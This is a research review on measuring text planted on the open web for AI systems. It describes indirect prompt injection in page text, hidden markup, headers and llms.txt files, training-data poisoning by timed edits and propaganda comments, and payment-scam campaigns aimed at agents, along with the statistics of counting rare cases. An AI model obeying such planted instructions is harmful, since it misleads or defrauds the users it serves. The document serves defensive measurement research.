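# Measuring Text Planted on the Open Web to Influence AI Agents and Training Data

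## What is being counted, and how it reaches AI systems

Some websites carry text written for the AI systems that read them. Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google describe examples in *AI threats in the wild* (2026), a report on their search through an archive of web pages. One site's source code contained an instruction, hidden from view in browsers, for any AI assistant reading the page to change its conversational tone. They classed it as a harmless prank. Another site had text meant to lure AI readers to a page that sends an endless stream of text, probably to make automated visitors waste resources or time out.

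AI-directed text is any website text addressed to an AI system, whether hostile, protective, joking or helpful. Researchers want to know how common it is, how often AI systems come across it, and how it affects them. These are separate questions, but people often quote a figure for one as if it applied to another.

### Two routes from a page to a model

A page's text can reach a language model while the model is at work, or earlier, during its training.

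A deployed model may fetch the page while doing a task for a user. Chatbots with web search do this, and so do AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them browse, run programs or send messages. The application puts the page's text into the model's input alongside the user's request and the developer's standing instructions, all as one stretch of natural language. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that many applications have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from the material the model is meant to work on. The model may therefore follow a sentence on the page that is phrased as an instruction.

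Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for placing instructions in content that an AI system will read while doing a task for somebody else. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker needs only a place to put text that the model is likely to retrieve, without access to the model or the victim's account. One of their tests used the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

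The training route starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and stores copies of what it finds. Developers extract the text from these copies, filter it, and train models on what is left. Training-data poisoning means placing text where developers will collect it, in order to change how the trained model behaves. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could do this. One method is to time the edit, because some datasets are periodic snapshots of the web and include only the version of a page that is online at the moment of capture. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, but a snapshot taken in those minutes keeps it.

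Text planted for training need not look like an instruction or address a machine at all. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used short passages, like those people leave in comment sections, that favoured one company over a competitor. A search for commands to AI systems would miss them. AI-directed text and poisoned training text therefore overlap, but neither category contains the other. Most of the large web scans look for commands, so they are much better evidence about the fetch route than about poisoning.

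### What a web server sends

When a browser requests a page, it receives much more than it displays. The server first sends response headers, which are short lines of technical information such as the file type and how long the browser may keep a copy. Site operators can add their own headers. The body follows, usually in HTML, the markup language of web pages. It contains the text visitors see, along with styling rules that set each passage's size, colour and position and whether it appears at all. It may also contain comments, which programmers leave for one another and browsers ignore; metadata, such as the description in a link preview; and structured data, which gives search engines facts in machine-readable form. Many sites also publish separate files for automated visitors. The best known is robots.txt, which specifies which pages crawlers may fetch.

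How much of this an AI system receives depends on the software that prepares the page for it. Khodayari and colleagues distinguish four common forms: plain text stripped of all markup, the HTML with its markup, the raw response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. A model that works from plain text never receives the headers, but it may well receive passages that no human visitor sees, because text extraction generally ignores styling. Saxton (2026) tested this in *Hidden prompts in web content*, using a mock council page about bin collections that contained six planted instructions for AI assistants. Extraction dropped two of them, and the other four reached the model as ordinary page text.

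A count of planted instructions can include many that an agent never reads. About 70% of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in places that browsers never display, and roughly half of all instances were in response headers. An agent that works from extracted text could visit every page in that half without reading the instruction in the header.

### Common Crawl

Several of the largest counts draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls that a foundation of the same name now runs about once a month. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl took two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (individual web server names). About 0.7 billion of the addresses had not appeared in any earlier crawl. The archive provides the full responses with their headers, and separately the metadata and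 extracted plain text, so researchers can search both the visible and hidden parts of a page.

Developers also build training datasets from the same archive. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open collection for training language models, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Text found in the archive has therefore already passed through the first step of the training route, though later filtering may still remove it. The archive is only a proxy for the fetch route, because agents visit the live web, including social media and pages behind logins that Common Crawl mostly lacks.

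### Why the object is hard to define

People use the same phrase for different purposes. A command to disregard earlier instructions may come from an attacker or a prankster, or may be quoted in a security tutorial. A publisher may use it to stop scrapers from reusing a biography, and an employer may put it in an application form to expose automated applicants. When Google's researchers ran a naive search for such phrases, most of what they found was benign, much of it in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. They also found site owners who asked AI systems to include relevant context so that summaries would be more useful to readers. They counted this as benign but noted that a small change, such as adding misinformation, would make it malicious.

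Some pages belong to several categories. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a 2026 article by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes many malicious instructions to explain them. It opens with a notice that AI agents should treat the contents as educational and follow none of the commands below. The page therefore contains both quoted attacks and an instruction that AI agents are meant to follow.

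Khodayari and colleagues settled such cases by function. They kept a match if the text worked as an instruction to an automated system, and discarded it if the text was description, quotation or explanation. This rule avoids guesses about motive, but it also covers a lot of text that few people would call an attack, arguably including Unit 42's protective notice.

Khodayari and colleagues reintroduced motive when they sorted the 15,387 confirmed instances by purpose. The largest group, with 8,469 instances, tells the AI system to produce garbage such as random numbers or repeated nonsense, and they classified it under offensive uses. Unit 42 places demands for irrelevant or endlessly repeated output in its lowest severity class, whose intent it describes as "Playful, protective or non-malicious". Whether more than half of the collection counts as attacks therefore depends on which classification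 is used. Unit 42's seems more plausible for much of this group, since Khodayari and colleagues themselves identify crawlers and scrapers as the group's main targets.

A study of llms.txt files shows how much a count can vary. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed the format in 2024 so that site owners could give language models a short guide to their pages. The file blocks nothing, and crawlers don't have to read it. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 non-empty files, which the foundation collected from a large random sample of hosts and some hosts already known to publish one. All of them are AI-directed text in the broad sense, because the format exists to address AI systems.

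| What counts | Files | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Any llms.txt file with content | 584,107 | 100% |
| Mild steering, such as asking the model to focus on certain pages | 3,793 | 0.65% |
| Promotion, such as asking it always to recommend a product | 102 | 0.017% |
| Phrases typical of prompt injection | 10 | 0.0017% |
| Injections that proved genuine on reading | 4 | 0.0007% |

The six ruled out on reading included an engineer's posts about how language models work, a software library's documentation, and chance matches on an everyday phrase. Of the other four, one was a security researcher's clearly labelled trap, and the rest were jokes or close to it. Common Crawl concluded that people with technical knowledge had written all four to make a point. A count limited to attempts to do harm might be zero.

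The count of 102 promotional files in the middle of the table is no more reliable than the bottom of the table, because it depends on how promotion is defined. A further 14,711 files came from a domain registrar's template for unused addresses and contain only a pitch to language models that the domain is for sale. Under a broader definition, these files would be added to the 102, increasing that count more than a hundredfold. Response headers show a similar gap between broad and narrow counts. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study for the security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) searched 217 million archived responses and found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents but only 30 injection attempts.

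### Instances, prevalence, exposure and effect

Even with a fixed definition, a study has to choose what unit to count. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 matches for their list of suspicious phrases in their portion of Common Crawl. After checking these, they confirmed 12,075 instances, on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. All four counts are correct, but the largest is almost a hundred times the smallest.

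Page and host counts differ because much of this text comes from templates, wordings that recur across many pages with small variations. One template that asks for a story appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to just 2 hosts. Another, which demands the endless repetition of a fixed string, appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. The first ranks higher by pages, but the second is about 500 times as widespread by hosts. Khodayari and colleagues recommend counting hosts for text that a site's operator has added, since one setting can copy it onto every page. They consider page counts a useful complement for text inside job advertisements or marketplace listings, where many independent authors share one host. The choice hardly matters for llms.txt, since Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports 584,107 files from 566,746 hosts.

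Prevalence is the share of a stated population that contains the text. Khodayari and colleagues searched a population of 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 crawl. They confirmed the text on about 8 pages and 11 hosts per million. Such a share is valid only if the confirmed cases come from the population they are divided by. The paper's abstract reports a larger total, 15,300 instances, alongside the same 1.2 billion addresses, but more than 3,300 of those came from Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which the team had queried for the suspicious phrases themselves. Those queries raise the number of affected hosts from 285 to 2,042, but they don't measure how common such hosts are.

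Exposure is how often AI systems in use encounter the text, and it depends on what they visit. Server logs give some idea of how far exposure can differ from prevalence. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined 137,210 domains that use the traffic-measurement service of Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Of these domains, 28% published an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. Named AI tools made about a fifth of the requests that the other files received. Linehan adds that a tool may fetch a file without reading it, so these figures are upper limits on use. They cover one month, one kind of file and customers more technical than website owners in general, and results for ordinary pages may differ.

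Exposure can also be high when prevalence is near zero. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented in 2026. One was a payment scam posing as software documentation, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. Both attackers first raised their sites' search rankings, which made agents more likely to find them. A few such pages would barely affect a prevalence estimate based on billions of pages.

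Khodayari and colleagues separately measured the remaining quantity, the effect on a model that does read the text. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the instructions they had found, with each page in all four forms. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% for plain text, and 8% for small models given plain text. It was only 0.2% for raw responses, but this is poor evidence of resistance because about a quarter of those runs ended in errors, mostly from pages too long for the model.

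Multiplying that 1.6% by the number of pages would not give the number of successful attacks, because the sample weighted each distinct wording equally, regardless of how many pages carried it. The models also only wrote summaries and had no tools to misuse. An agent with access to email or a payment account might be more or less vulnerable.

On the training route, the counterpart of exposure is the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in a finished training corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated this probability for public comments. They then trained models on known amounts of planted text in a separate experiment to see whether the models' preferences shifted.

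## The statistics of counting something rare

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed instructions to AI systems on about 8 pages per million in the part of Common Crawl they studied. If that were the true rate, a random sample of 17,000 pages would contain 0.14 affected pages on average, and about 87% of such samples would contain none. Researchers once labelled roughly that many pages by hand to study web spam. Medicine, ecology and content moderation have standard tools for rare or hidden cases, and these help show what conclusions a count of AI-directed text can support.

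### Random samples

A sample with no planted text still limits how common such text can be. If a share p of all pages is affected, the chance that n independent random pages include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The *rule of three* therefore takes 3/n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval when a sample contains no cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as n exceeds 30.

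If a survey of 3 million random pages found no planted text, the upper limit on the rate of such text would be about 1 per million pages. If the survey covered only 17,000 pages and found none, the limit would be about 176 per million, 22 times the rate in Common Crawl.

Estimating the rate itself takes many more pages. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules. Liu says that keeping the relative error to 20% or less requires roughly 100 positive cases. A random count of 100 has a standard deviation of about 10, so a 95% interval extends about 20 cases, or 20%, each way. At 8 per million, finding 100 cases would mean reviewing 12.5 million pages, which would take one person about 100 working years at one minute per page.

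These calculations also require drawing pages at random from a list, and nobody has a list of the whole web. *Index size and estimation*, part of a 2008 textbook on search engines, explains that a server can generate an unlimited number of valid pages, so the web has no fixed size. Collecting the pages found at random internet addresses favours sites with few pages. An archive such as Common Crawl provides a finite list, but a sample from it describes only the archive.

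### Imperfect detectors

A software detector can scan every page in an archive, but it makes mistakes. Its recall, r, is the share of affected pages it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of clean pages it flags. The table shows a hypothetical scan of 1.2 billion pages, of which 8 per million are affected. The detector has 90% recall and raises one false alarm per 10,000 clean pages.

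| | Affected pages | Clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,640 | about 120,000 |
| Not flagged | 960 | about 1,199,870,000 |
| Total | 9,600 | 1,199,990,400 |

Only 8,640 of about 128,600 flagged pages are real, a precision of just under 7%. The general formula is

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

There are about 125,000 clean pages for every affected one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false detections than true ones. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 7.4%. For precision to reach 50%, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 140,000 clean pages.

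The same arithmetic applies to less extreme cases. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest runs every day. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of all detections are false. They therefore adjust the language model that labels their samples so that it raises as few false alarms as possible while keeping recall above a set level.

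A search for exact phrases can be much more precise than the hypothetical detector. Khodayari and colleagues, for example, confirmed 43% of their matches in Common Crawl. But a narrow list of phrases lowers recall, which they did not measure.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with diagnostic tests. They often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive and review. The share of pages that a detector flags, q, is the sum of true detections and false alarms:

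q = rp + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the corrected prevalence:

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

The hypothetical detector flags 107.2 pages per million. Subtracting the 100 per million that are false alarms and dividing by about 0.9 gives the correct answer, 8 per million. But this works only because the example supplies the exact value of f. If the researchers believed f was 110 per million, they would get −3 per million, which is impossible, and if they believed it was 90, they would get 19. A 10% error in f changes the result this much because the correction subtracts one large number from another that is almost the same size.

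Measuring f precisely enough would take more reading than measuring the rate directly. If people tested this detector on 100 million pages they knew to be clean, the remaining uncertainty about f would still leave the corrected rate uncertain by about 2 per million in each direction. If they read 100 million random pages instead, they could measure the rate to within about 0.6 per million without a detector.

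Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the problem. In an East African health survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The false-alarm rate used in the correction came from a separate study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the formula often gives negative prevalence estimates.

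The correction also requires values of r and f that hold for the population under study. A detector may have much higher recall on a collection of published attacks than on the open web, where people use wordings that nobody has collected.

Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate, and apply the correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the hypothetical scan, f is 93% of the measured rate, so the correction is necessary but too unstable to use. The practical alternative is to read every flagged page, which would take one person about a year. This would remove the false alarms but would not find the 960 pages the scan missed.

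### Clustering

The rule of three and Liu's figure of 100 cases both assume that pages are independent. Pages on the same host often aren't, because they share templates. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + ICC × (m − 1).

Here m is the number of sampled pages per host. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 if pages from the same host are no more alike than pages from different hosts, and 1 if all pages from the same host are identical in the property being measured. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent pages that would be equally informative.

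In health surveys the effect is usually modest. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)*, the plan for a national survey, assumes 40 to 50 people per location and correlations between 0.005 and 0.036, which give design effects between about 1.2 and 2.8.

Website templates can produce much larger design effects. In a hypothetical sample of 100 pages from each of 100 hosts, with a correlation of 0.9 between pages on the same host, the design effect is about 90. The 10,000 pages then provide about as much information as 111 independent pages. If none of them contained the text, the upper limit from the rule of three should be about 2.7%, not the 0.03% obtained by treating all 10,000 as independent. Adding hosts would help far more than adding pages from the same hosts, and the German survey's designers made the same recommendation about locations.

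Sampling individual pages at random from a finished archive avoids this problem, as long as the conclusions concern only that archive. But a crawl that misses a host misses all of its pages. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 548 pages of a single host, about 5% of all the affected pages in their combined collection. Missing that host would have noticeably lowered their count.

Detection errors also come in clusters. In the same collection, 54 of 363 templates accounted for 95% of instances. A phrase list that lacks the wording of one common template will miss every page that uses that template. For the same reason, a recall figure based on thousands of test pages may depend on only a few dozen wordings.

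### Unequal sampling and two-stage checks

Finding what a detector missed means reading pages that it did not flag. Since most of them are clean, researchers can save effort by dividing the pages into groups, called strata, and checking the more suspicious groups more heavily. They must then correct for the uneven selection. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* does this by counting each affected page in the sample as 1/π pages, where π is the chance that the design had of selecting it:

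estimated total = sum of 1/π over all affected pages in the sample.

Suppose a detector marks 10,000 of a million pages as suspicious. Reviewers read one in ten of these and find 50 affected pages, so each counts as 10. They also read 990 of the remaining 990,000 pages, or one in a thousand, and find a single affected page, which counts as 1,000. The estimated total is 1,500, and that single page accounts for two thirds of it. The estimate would have been 500 if reviewers had found no affected pages in the second sample, and 2,500 if they had found two.

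The reviewers in the example put too much effort into the suspicious group. Liu shows that the sampling rate should rise with the square root of the share of positive cases in each group. The suspicious pages appear to be about 50 times as likely to be affected as the rest, which would justify sampling them at about 7 times the rate, but the reviewers used 100 times.

Even a well-chosen sampling design can make an estimate look more precise than it is. In one of Liu's simulations, a sample of 10,000 contained an average of 6.7 positive cases from the low-risk group. About a third of the time it contained five or fewer, and the calculated standard error was then at least 9% too small. Liu also warns that people who break the rules may learn to produce content that classifiers score as harmless, which would make old scores a poor guide to where the cases are. Including some ordinary random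 sampling protects against this by keeping any single case from receiving a very large weight.

The estimator is unbiased only if every page has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Pinterest's system meets this condition by giving a small minimum weight to every item that users viewed that day, including items that have no risk score yet. It also counts views instead of items, so a picture that a thousand people saw counts a thousand times as much as one that a single person saw. The result measures exposure more than prevalence. Pinterest can calculate it because it records every view. A similar figure for AI agents would require logs of the pages they fetch.

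### Capture–recapture

Where no list covers a whole population, two incomplete lists can give an idea of its size. Ecologists use the method for wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later count how many of a new catch carry marks. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ animals and m animals appear in both, the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate* of the population is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Marked animals should make up the same share of the new catch, m/n₂, as of the whole population, n₁/N. When the overlap, m, is small, researchers often use Chapman's corrected estimate of N, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

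Suppose two teams search for hosts with AI-directed text. One lists 200 hosts, the other lists 150, and 30 hosts are on both lists. The estimated total is 1,000 hosts, or 978 with Chapman's correction. The two lists together contain 320 hosts, so about two thirds of the total would be on neither.

This hypothetical result holds only if the lists are independent and every host is equally easy to find. If both teams began with the same published phrases, they would tend to find the same hosts. An overlap of 75 would reduce the estimate to 400, even if the true number were 1,000. If the teams specialised in different kinds of site, they would tend to find fewer hosts in common, and an overlap of 10 would raise the estimate to 3,000.

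Attempts to measure the web, recounted in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026), have shown how serious this dependence can be. In 1998 Lawrence and Giles compared the results of six search engines to estimate how many pages search engines could index. They presented their figure as a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. In 2004 Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data with a model in which some pages were easier to find than others, and their estimate was about 2.5 times as large.

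Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, applied the method to academic documents in English. They chose 150 papers and collected the documents that Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search listed as citing them. About 41.8% of the documents from Google Scholar were also in Microsoft's index. Microsoft's index held about 47.8 million English documents, and dividing this by 0.418 gave an estimated total of 114 million. They also called their result a lower bound, because a document that one search engine has found is more likely than average to be in the other.

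Researchers have also used the method to count fraud. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) compared two reports of phishing sites, which imitate trusted services to steal passwords and other data, over 80 days. Phishers often run many similar sites, so the study grouped sites with similar behaviour into scams. It concluded that the reports covered about 40% of scams but about 80% of the blocks of 256 internet addresses that hosted them. An estimate for AI-directed text would likewise depend on whether researchers matched pages, hosts or templates.

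Paris and colleagues estimated coverage from a single archive by comparing 15 crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021. If each crawl captures a share c of the available addresses, and a share α of addresses survives each year, then the expected overlap between two crawls t years apart is c × αᵗ. Fitting this curve to the observed overlaps and extending it back to t = 0 gives c, the overlap that two independent crawls would have at the same moment. They estimated that a crawl captured 46% of the addresses it could have reached and that 73% of addresses survived from one year to the next. However, if the crawler tended to return to the same pages, the overlap would be higher at every interval, which would raise the estimate of c and make the 46% too high.

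Khodayari and colleagues' sources would not be independent lists either. The researchers searched Common Crawl, Shodan and Censys for the same phrases, so all three searches miss text worded differently. The overlaps might help to estimate how many hosts carry the listed phrases, but not how many carry only text in other wordings.

### Lower bounds and estimates

A count of confirmed cases is a lower bound if the cases are genuine, none is counted twice, and all belong to the population in question. Khodayari and colleagues describe their result as a "precision-oriented, lower bound" measurement. They accepted every match in a response header without reading it in context, because such phrases are very unlikely to occur there by accident. This seems reasonable, but it means the lower bound depends partly on an assumption.

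Khodayari and colleagues found 9,676 affected pages, so the whole web contains at least that many. The rate they measured is a minimum only for the pages they searched, and the rate elsewhere could be higher or lower.

Researchers would need to know the detector's recall to turn the count into an estimate. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their phrases may miss implicit, disguised, non-English and new instructions, and that their method ignores images. To measure how much the detector misses, reviewers would have to read a sample of unflagged pages without relying on the phrase list. In the hypothetical scan of 1.2 billion pages, finding nothing in 30,000 unflagged pages would allow for up to 120,000 missed pages, about 14 times the number of true detections. Finding nothing in 3 million would reduce the limit to 1,200. Both limits assume that pages are independent, so samples with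 many pages per host would have to be larger.

Better sampling can reduce this effort. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) used simulations to show that stratified sampling with trained classifiers can estimate recall efficiently, and applied the approach to part of Reddit. The efficiency gain depends on the classifiers giving missed cases higher scores than ordinary content. Planted text that the classifier scores like ordinary content would be as hard to find as in a plain random sample. Weighting also cannot extend an estimate to pages that had no chance of entering the archive.

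## How web spam and search poisoning were counted

Web spam, the nearest predecessor of AI-directed text, consists of pages created to mislead search engines into sending visitors to particular sites. Spammers write more for software than for readers, and sometimes put text where browsers don't display it. Researchers have counted web spam since the early 2000s, first in random samples of crawled pages and later in the results of chosen search queries. When the target was rarer, they ran a lightweight filter over a very large index and closely examined only the pages it flagged.

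### Random pages from a crawl

In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork started from the idea that machine-generated pages are statistically unusual. They compared properties such as the links between pages, the words on them and changes in their content over time, and found that pages with extreme values were very likely to be spam.

Estimating how much spam a crawl contains requires someone to read a sample of its pages, because a search for outliers misses spam that looks ordinary. *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), a blog summary of the paper, reports two such samples. One, from a crawl of 150 million addresses, had 61 spam pages among 751 (8.1%). The other, from a crawl of 429 million pages, had 37 among 535 (6.9%). Samples this small were useful only because spam was so common. Each percentage has a 95% margin of error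 of about 2 percentage points, so the two results are compatible.

In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues started with 105 million pages that the crawler of MSN Search, Microsoft's search engine, had collected in August 2004. About 54% were in English. The researchers read a random sample of 17,168 English pages and labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

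One study counted a page as spam if its maker's sole purpose was to raise the ranking of that page or related ones, without making it more useful to a viewer. This rule depends on motive, which a reader can often infer from the page. The study's example page was full of popular search words and had nothing useful for a person to read.

The 105 million pages were not a random sample of the web. The crawler favoured well-connected and important pages and already discarded some spam. Ntoulas and colleagues therefore argued that their figure was a conservative estimate, and that it approximated what search users would see, since search engines tend to rank such pages highly. The estimate may not be conservative, however, because spammers built networks of links to make their pages look important, so the crawler's preference for well-connected pages could also have brought in extra spam.

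The spam rate also varied widely within the crawl. In separate random samples from the most common domain endings, about 70% of .biz pages and 35% of .us pages were spam, but none of the .edu pages were. About 25% of French pages and 22% of German pages were spam. A crawl of the same web with a different mix of domains or languages would have given a different overall rate.

Ntoulas and colleagues then tested whether software could recognise the spam they had labelled. One of their best clues was how much a page shrank under file compression, which replaces repeated text with short references. Of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. But few pages were that repetitive, and a detector that used compression alone found only 27.9% of the spam.

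Combining many clues worked much better than using one alone. The researchers trained a decision tree, a sequence of simple checks that ends in a label, on nine tenths of the pages and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing. The best version built a series of trees, each giving more weight to pages that earlier trees had misclassified, and combined their votes. It found 86.2% of the spam, and 91.1% of the pages it flagged were spam.

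That precision would fall sharply if the target text were rare. The best version wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 clean pages, or 1.3%. If the target text were as rare as the text Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 2,000 pages for every real case.

Most of the clues would not help find text planted for AI systems either. Word counts, title lengths and compression describe a page as a whole, and spammers generally filled whole pages. Adding a single instruction for an AI system to an ordinary page barely changes these measurements. Ntoulas and colleagues also calculated how much of each page's data consisted of visible words. Hidden text would lower this share, but they found that spam became more common as it rose. Spam pages often had little markup because nobody had tried to make them attractive.

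Searching for repeated phrases has more in common with current searches for AI-directed text. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2005), in *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web*, followed up a large number of spam pages from a handful of servers in Germany. Software had assembled the pages from a large stock of grammatical German sentences, so each sentence looked normal by itself but recurred from page to page. Much AI-directed text also comes from templates. However, repetition alone proves little, because licences, cookie notices and other harmless boilerplate also recur. Searching for repetition also misses text written for a single page.

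### Host labels and agreement between judges

Other researchers labelled whole hosts instead of pages. *WEBSPAM-UK2006* is a public collection that Carlos Castillo, Debora Donato and colleagues described in 2006. A laboratory at the University of Milan downloaded a large set of pages from the .uk domain in May 2006, and volunteers followed written guidelines to label hosts as spam or not spam. The collection includes the pages and the links between hosts, so researchers can test different kinds of detector on the same material.

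Labeling whole hosts works well for sites built entirely for spam, but poorly when the planted text is on one page of a large site or in a visitor's comment.

A collection made for testing detectors also isn't necessarily suitable for estimating prevalence. In 2009 three other researchers contributed labels to *WEBSPAM-UK2006* for 152 more spam hosts they had found by inspecting large groups of closely interlinked hosts. These labels are useful for training a detector, but adding them to the original labels would raise the apparent share of spam even if the .uk web hadn't changed, because the researchers had looked where spam was likely. Collections of reported prompt injections have the same limitation.

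Using several judges makes it possible to measure how far they agree. Raw agreement is a poor measure when most cases are clean, because two judges who label almost everything clean will agree most of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

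Suppose two judges examine 1,000 hosts and each labels 140 as spam, a rate similar to the one for English pages in 2004. If they agree on 100 of the spam hosts, they agree on 92% of all hosts, and kappa is 0.67. If they instead check a million pages for AI-directed text and each marks 10, with only 2 in common, they agree on 99.998% of the pages but kappa is only 0.2, so raw agreement is almost meaningless for rare text.

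False alarms by human judges also matter more when the text is rare. A second judge can reduce them by rechecking only the marked pages, although this doesn't recover cases that the first judge missed.

Careful readers may still disagree about whether a page is a deliberate attempt to manipulate a search engine or merely bad, because its text may not show which. Counting every junk page as spam, whatever its author intended, avoids the question and makes labelling easier, but the figure then measures junk pages rather than deliberate manipulation. Khodayari and colleagues made a similar choice when they counted any text that functions as an instruction to an automated system.

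### Sampling search results

Most pages in a crawl have few visitors. To find out what people actually encounter, researchers sampled the results of search queries instead.

In *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (2011), Leontiadis, Moore and Christin studied hacked websites that send visitors to online pharmacies. Attackers make such a site show search crawlers a page full of drug-related phrases and links so that it ranks well for drug searches. Someone who clicks on the search result is sent to a pharmacy, while someone who types in the address sees the normal site. This form of cloaking helps explain why owners often don't notice the problem.

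From April to October 2010, the researchers' software sent 218 drug-related queries to Google every day and saved the top 64 results for each, or 13,952 results a day. A second program visited each address as if it were a person arriving from the search page. The researchers counted a site as infected if it redirected the program to a different website.

Legitimate sites sometimes redirect visitors too, so the researchers checked their rule. For 63% of the redirecting sites, at least one address in the redirection chain contained a known drug term, and 86% led to the same website as ten others. Of the redirecting sites, 93% had at least one of these signs, and the researchers expected that most of the rest were infected as well. Their rule had an advantage over the spam labels because it relied on an observable event rather than a reader's opinion of a page.

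The six months of searches returned 137,354 distinct addresses, of which 32% were actively redirecting visitors. Only 12 addresses belonged to legitimate pharmacies. As with AI-directed text, counting addresses rather than domains made a large difference. Infected sites supplied 54% of the addresses, including some that did not redirect, but only 20% of the domains.

None of these figures is a prevalence for the web as a whole. The infected domains, 4,652 of them, were a tiny fraction of all domains, but they were in the places where people looking for drugs would see them. Leontiadis and colleagues also took account of how prominent each one was. They gave each domain an impact score by adding up a weight for every query and day on which it appeared and redirected visitors:

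weight = 0.5^((r − 1)/10),

where r is the position in the search results. The first result counts as 1, the eleventh as one half and the twenty-first as one quarter. The top 1% of infected domains had 32% of the total impact, and the top 10% had 81%.

Domains ending in .edu made up 6% of infected domains but had 35% of the impact. In the random sample of 2004, by contrast, none of the .edu pages were spam. Ntoulas and colleagues were mostly looking for pages created as spam, whereas the pharmacy advertisers had taken over respected sites that already ranked well, many of them at universities. A low spam rate in one kind of domain is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low when attackers change their methods.

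The impact score only approximates exposure. The halving rule is a heuristic that the researchers did not derive from clicks on these results. The score also counts all queries equally, although some had fewer than 100 searches a month and the most popular had 246,000. A version for AI agents would need different weights. For example, if an agent always fetched only the first five results, those five would need equal weight and all lower results would need a weight of zero.

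*A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann, Potthast and Stein, 2024) compared search results with the web more directly, using 7,392 product-review queries. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of adapting pages so that they rank higher. The trade news site Search Engine Roundtable reports that the team removed near-duplicates and badly worded queries by hand, then collected results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

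According to a passage of the study quoted on the research blog beSpacific, only a small portion of product reviews on the web used affiliate marketing, in which a site earns commission on sales through its links, but most search results did. Higher-ranked pages also tended to be more heavily optimized and showed signs of lower text quality. The measured share of affiliate marketing therefore depended on whether the sample was random pages or search results.

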